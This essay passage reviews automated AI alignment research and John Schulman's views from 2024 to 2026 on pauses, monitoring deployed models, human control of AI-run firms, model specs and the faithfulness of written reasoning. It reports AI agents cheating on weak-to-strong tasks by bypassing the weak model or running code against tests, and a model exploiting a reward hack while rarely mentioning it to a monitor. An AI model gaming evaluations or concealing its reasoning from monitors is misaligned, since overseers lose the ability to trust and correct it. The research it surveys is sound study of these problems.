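In the problem, a weak model labels some data, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The weak model stands in for a person supervising a smarter AI. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

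(S − W) / (C − W)

Here W is the weak model's performance, S is the strong model's after learning from the weak one, and C is the strong model's after learning from correct labels. If these were 60, 70 and 80 per cent, the score would be 0.5.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, inventing methods, running experiments and sharing results on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in total. One of their methods trained the strong model on only half the examples, favouring those with the same labels as other examples that the strong model represented as similar.

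The top score is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit results as often as they liked and saw their score on the test data each time, so they may have partly fitted their methods to that test. In more informative trials on other tasks, the best method, with some retuning, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, they found no statistically significant improvement, though they made only a simple attempt.

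The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, and had the strong model choose it without using the weak model. Another was supposed to predict which programs were correct, but ran them against tests to find out. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

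The experiment is strong evidence that AI can do alignment research at a human level when the problem is well defined. It is much weaker evidence that people can judge such research, because the researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score. Anthropic acknowledged in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that most alignment problems are less neat. It suggested that the main bottleneck could move from producing ideas to evaluating them, and that AI researchers might in time develop an "alien science" that people cannot verify. It also hoped that better methods for learning from weak supervision could help train AI to judge fuzzier work. People would then be relying on those methods where they cannot calculate a score to check them.

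In August 2026 Anthropic released a follow-up in which Claude trained other models to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery. For deception, the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, remained effective in a separate audit with longer conversations, and outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers. This goes beyond the April experiment because it addresses faults that developers want to remove. People must still find a way to measure each fault first, and Anthropic called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

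OpenAI published estimates of its own agents' performance in November, in *Research acceleration* (2026). They cover AI research in general. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed the following shares of research tasks without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
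| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that people were "still central to AI development". The rapid rise supports the premise about ability, at least for short tasks. It also supports Ladish's worry, since the same agents speed up the development of more capable models.

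The premise that nobody knows a method that will work at every level of capability stood in late 2026 much as it had in 2022. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent RLHF, had recently joined the company's board when he gave an interview that November as a private citizen. According to the summary in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution while AI is rapidly improving itself.

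Human reviewers might then have very little time. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft, because otherwise they might be unable to slow down even if they saw their AI systems going wrong.

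## Monitoring, human control and AI research: his statements from 2024 to 2026

Two and a half years before Christiano called for a pause, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman what a pause would be for. At the time, Schulman led post-training at OpenAI, which turns a model that predicts text into a usable assistant. In the interview, published in May 2024 as *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked what the plan would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, arrived the following year.

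Schulman did not expect AGI that soon, though he thought it could come in two or three years. If it came early, he would want to slow down training and deployment, because "our understanding is still rudimentary in a lot of ways". That might mean not training a smarter version, isolating the system from the outside world, or limiting how widely it was used. A company that held back alone would only fall behind, so the large developers would have to agree on limits. He thought this was possible because few organisations can afford to train the largest models, but he was unsure how long an agreement could last.

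Patel asked several times what everyone would be waiting for. "I don't have a good answer to that," Schulman said. He added that once the companies had coordinated and felt able to solve the technical problems of alignment, they could release AIs that act as extensions of people's wills and resist catastrophic misuse. He did not say what work during a pause would get them to that point. One possibility was the plan he signed in 2022, under which AI systems would do the alignment research while people reviewed it. Schulman did not mention that plan, but Patel did not ask about it either, so the omission is no sign that Schulman had dropped the idea.

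### Watching the deployed system

Schulman hoped a pause would never be necessary. He preferred companies to keep releasing systems that were each slightly better than the last, with safety improving alongside capability, and to slow down if things began to look frightening. He thought that holding everything back and then releasing it at once would let a dangerous amount of untested capability build up.

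Schulman listed precautions for a sudden jump in capability. During training, developers would run many tests for misbehaviour and unexpected new abilities. Before release, they would simulate deployment and have people attack the system, under conditions more likely to make it fail than real use. After release, there might be "something watching over the deployed AIs" for signs of trouble. He wanted several such defences at once, so that a well-behaved model would also be hard to misuse and constantly monitored.

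In Schulman's earlier proposals, AI wrote critiques to help a person decide what to reward in training, whereas a monitor checks for failures that training did not prevent. A monitor is less useful if it fails in the same places as the model it watches. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1 task out of 10,000, and a monitor misses 1 harmful act in 20. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 1 task in 200,000 ends in undetected harm. But if the monitor is a copy of the model, it may miss the same harmful acts that the model wrongly classifies as acceptable, in which case it adds almost no protection.

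Schulman also wanted developers to check that training gave a model no reason to turn against people. He considered ordinary RLHF very safe in this respect, as he had at Berkeley in 2023. He conceded that a model trained on long tasks with tools might do many strange things to get its result, but he found it hard to imagine why it would try to take over the world to write a small web application. He worried more about open-ended instructions such as "make money".

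Within days of the interview, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and Schulman took over what remained of the company's long-term alignment work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the interview to see how Schulman thought about his new job. Mowshowitz was pleasantly surprised by how readily Schulman admitted uncertainty, and granted that nobody else had a good plan for AGI arriving early at several companies. But he thought Schulman's proposed responses were far from adequate for the stakes. They relied on gradual progress and more of the same imperfect measures, many of which, he argued, could fail at once against a system able to outwit its overseers. The web application example also troubled him, because a system given a limited task might still act well outside it. One of his readers was harsher, pointing out how many of the precautions, including basic ones such as isolating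 the system, began with "maybe".

The criticism of gradualism is the most serious of these because, as Yudkowsky argued in 2022, nobody may be able to correct the first serious failure. Schulman recognised the difficulty, since he treated a sudden jump as a separate case, but he said he had no general answer to how anyone would know that such a system was safe to release.

### Keeping people in charge

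Patel also asked about the case in which AI improves steadily until it can run whole companies. Schulman hoped that people would still be "the drivers of what the AIs end up doing". He said that AI has no desires of its own unless developers put them there, while people will always have different things they want to pursue. He wanted people to make the important decisions in a business even when a model could run it successfully.

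Patel objected that anyone who did this would be at a competitive disadvantage. He compared the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a process that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 10 of them spent on human oversight. If AI does the other 90 hours of work a hundred times faster, the project takes 10.9 hours. A rival that drops the oversight finishes in 0.9 hours, about twelve times as fast, and that ratio grows as AI gets faster.

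Schulman replied that if firms without people outcompeted the rest, governments would have to forbid them. Patel asked how anyone could check every company, define which processes were important enough to need a person, and persuade China to do the same. Schulman said that either every country would have to agree or model providers would have to impose the requirement, and that neither would be easy.

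He then questioned whether firms run by AI would be better. They might do well most of the time but fail badly in strange situations, because AI learns less than a person from a few examples. Making people legally liable for the damage would give firms a reason to keep someone in charge. If alignment were completely solved and AIs were more accountable than people, he might accept letting them run firms, but he considered that far off.

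This argument is stronger for the near future than for later. A firm will pay for oversight if it expects to bear the cost of a disaster, but it can't cover a cost greater than its own worth. The argument also weakens as AI becomes more reliable, which is when Patel's competitive pressure would be strongest.

### Putting preferences into words

If people are to stay in charge of AI models, they need a way to tell the models what they want. When Schulman spoke to Patel, OpenAI was about to publish its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Schulman said it covers how to weigh the interests of users, developers who build on the models, OpenAI and everyone else, with examples where these conflict. He thought a fairly long document could capture most of what a reward model learns from a large set of human comparisons, because large models already understand many of the ideas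 involved. A model may need very little instruction on an idea it already understands. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. About 30 examples of the model admitting that it couldn't do such things were enough to correct this, even for abilities the examples didn't mention.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar, Heidecke and colleagues at OpenAI, including Schulman, tested the idea that a model can apply preferences that people have written down. Human raters had sometimes misapplied the company's safety policy. For instance, when judging replies to people at risk of self-harm, some preferred replies that gave an American helpline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

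The researchers broke the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or that it lectures the user. A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true of a given answer. The researchers combined these estimates into a score, using weights fitted to a small set of examples. During reinforcement learning, they added this score to the ordinary reward model's score.

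Mu and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, which here is high only if a model both avoids unsafe answers and doesn't refuse harmless requests. Their method scored 97.1. A model trained on human safety judgements scored 91.7 because it was very safe but refused too often. The result depends on the rules being easy to state. They acknowledged that it would be much harder to write rules for what makes a good essay, and that moving safety judgements from people to models reduces human oversight. Unlike the 2022 critique method, this one doesn't need people to judge the individual answers used in training.

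Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He left Anthropic after about six months. In early 2025 he joined Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, where he is chief scientist.

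Written rules also have to be consistent, and models can help check this. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, again including Schulman, had a model write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, such as a company's profits and fairness to its customers. They gave these requests to twelve leading models, whose answers diverged significantly in over 70,000 cases.

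OpenAI trains its models to follow the same Model Spec, so when they respond very differently to one request, the document may be ambiguous or may contradict itself. Frequent violations of the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common on requests where the models' responses differed widely as on other requests. The models that judged compliance also disagreed with one another fairly often, partly because they interpreted the same wording differently. A person can settle such a case by rewriting the rule. Comparing the models' responses cannot reveal a mistake that all the models share, because they would then agree.

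### What a monitor can see

Models that reason step by step in writing before they answer seem unusually easy to monitor, since a monitor can read the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which Schulman and Leike coauthored, tested how much that reasoning leaves out. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

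Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. A monitor that caught every mention would therefore have missed three out of four cases with Claude. Both models mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. Reinforcement learning on demanding tasks raised the rate at first, but it then levelled off well below 50 per cent.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to exploit this on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in five of the six versions it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. This is close to the failure a monitor would most need to catch, in which a model earns reward without doing the task.

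The experiment may understate how useful monitoring is, because a model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning but might be unable to plan a long and difficult act of sabotage that way. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. The monitor in Schulman's 2024 proposal therefore also has to examine what a deployed AI does, which again requires judging work that may look sound but be wrong.

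### Training the checker, and choosing its standards

In a December 2025 interview with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, Schulman discussed training generators and verifiers together, according to daily.dev. A generator produces answers and a verifier judges them. Training them together lets the verifier learn from the generator's latest ways of exploiting its errors, which should limit the overoptimisation that Schulman had helped to measure in 2022.

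But the verifier needs something outside the pair to learn from. In programming, tests can show that the verifier approved code that fails. An argument about AI safety may have no such test, and two models that learn only from each other can come to share a mistake. The same interview covered training several models against one another in games, a broad family of methods that includes debate. It also covered the challenges of coordination between the major AI companies, on which his answer about a pause had depended.

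Schulman made modest use of AI in his own research at the time. He said that when he had an idea he would "fire off a bunch of questions to GPT-5 Pro" and have it search the literature, or write a paragraph and ask the model to develop it. He still supplied the ideas and made the final judgement, which is closer to the assistance he described in 2021 than to the automated research of the 2022 plan.

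In July 2026 Schulman's company, Thinking Machines, published its view of human involvement in a post titled *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. It is a company statement, and none of it can be credited to Schulman personally. *The Future Worth Building Is Human* argues that AI can work alone in chess and mathematics because the goal is fixed and everyone can see the rules, but a shopkeeper's goals change constantly and much of what the shopkeeper knows is not written down. It concludes that AI should learn from people as they work and know "when to act alone and when to invite oversight and feedback".

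The post also criticises using models to judge models. Each large company trains its next model partly on data and rewards produced by the previous one, so every generation is "raised on its parent's outputs and judged by its parent's tastes". Everyone who uses the model then gets the same character, and whoever controls the company controls the model's values. Thinking Machines wants organisations to train models on their own values instead, by changing the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The company argues that typed instructions change a model only superficially, and that a model they could change deeply would be easy to attack.

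Schulman had noticed a version of this problem in 2024, when he told Patel that some people hired to judge or write answers might be pasting the task into a chatbot, which could be one reason chatbots sounded alike. He made the point more strongly in September 2026, in a discussion that 张 reported in the Chinese article *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. According to 张, Schulman was concerned that open-weight models had come to write like Claude because so many developers train on its output.

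Greater variety would make it less likely that one judge's bias spreads everywhere, but it does much less for the problem that Schulman began with. A shopkeeper can say whether a pricing assistant is pursuing the right goal, but still cannot find the line in 4,000 that charges a customer twice. The proposal also makes it harder to carry out his 2024 suggestion that model providers insist on a person overseeing every AI-run firm. Providers would need some control over how firms use the models, and a firm that owns its model's weights can run it without them. The company accepts that people who can shape a model deeply can also make it harmful, and says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking ownership away. It also sells tools for customising models, so it has a commercial interest in making this argument.

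### What still holds AI research back

The September discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), was about how soon AI might take over AI research. Patel asked Schulman, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten what the most likely technical reason would be if superintelligence had not transformed the world by 2036.

Schulman answered that people keep running into areas where a model has worse judgement than they do, or where "the models can't check themselves well enough". A new model amazes everyone, then starts to feel dumb after a month or so, and this might happen more times than people expect. A model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because everything the model does poorly still holds the researcher up. Schulman was explaining how progress might disappoint,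 not forecasting that it would. He treated checking as a limit on the speed of research, whereas in 2021 he had presented it mainly as a problem of supervision.

According to 张, Schulman expected that deciding what people want would be the last task left to humans, even once AI does all the technical work. He described this as the first part of alignment, which is working out the right goal before trying to achieve it. He said post-training teams are large because people have to decide how a model should behave in a great many situations. His earlier definition of alignment did not specify who works out what the right thing is.

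O'Neill made a related distinction between research that improves a known measure and research that changes what people think is worth measuring. Schulman gave an example from OpenAI's early years, when there was an intuition that training a model only to predict text would not produce intelligence. The important parts of language seemed too small a share of the total to stand out from the noise, so it seemed researchers would have to design a better goal, but text prediction worked. The example shows that experts can badly misjudge a goal before anyone has tried it, which is a reason to doubt that people could specify the right goals for an automated researcher in advance and leave it to work.

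Schulman also stressed how much the field depends on models generalizing beyond their training. Training on tasks with checkable answers has improved performance on tasks without them, which he said nobody had reason to expect beforehand. If that continues, models may get better at judging research without checkable answers, though people would still have to test that judgement independently.

Schulman predicted that AI would make AI researchers ten times more productive within two years, and would surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer in three to four years. He thought AI research would be one of the easier kinds of work for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics. In May 2024, when Patel asked when AI would replace him in his own job, he had said maybe five years. That estimate and the three-to-four-year forecast both give a date of about 2029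 or 2030.
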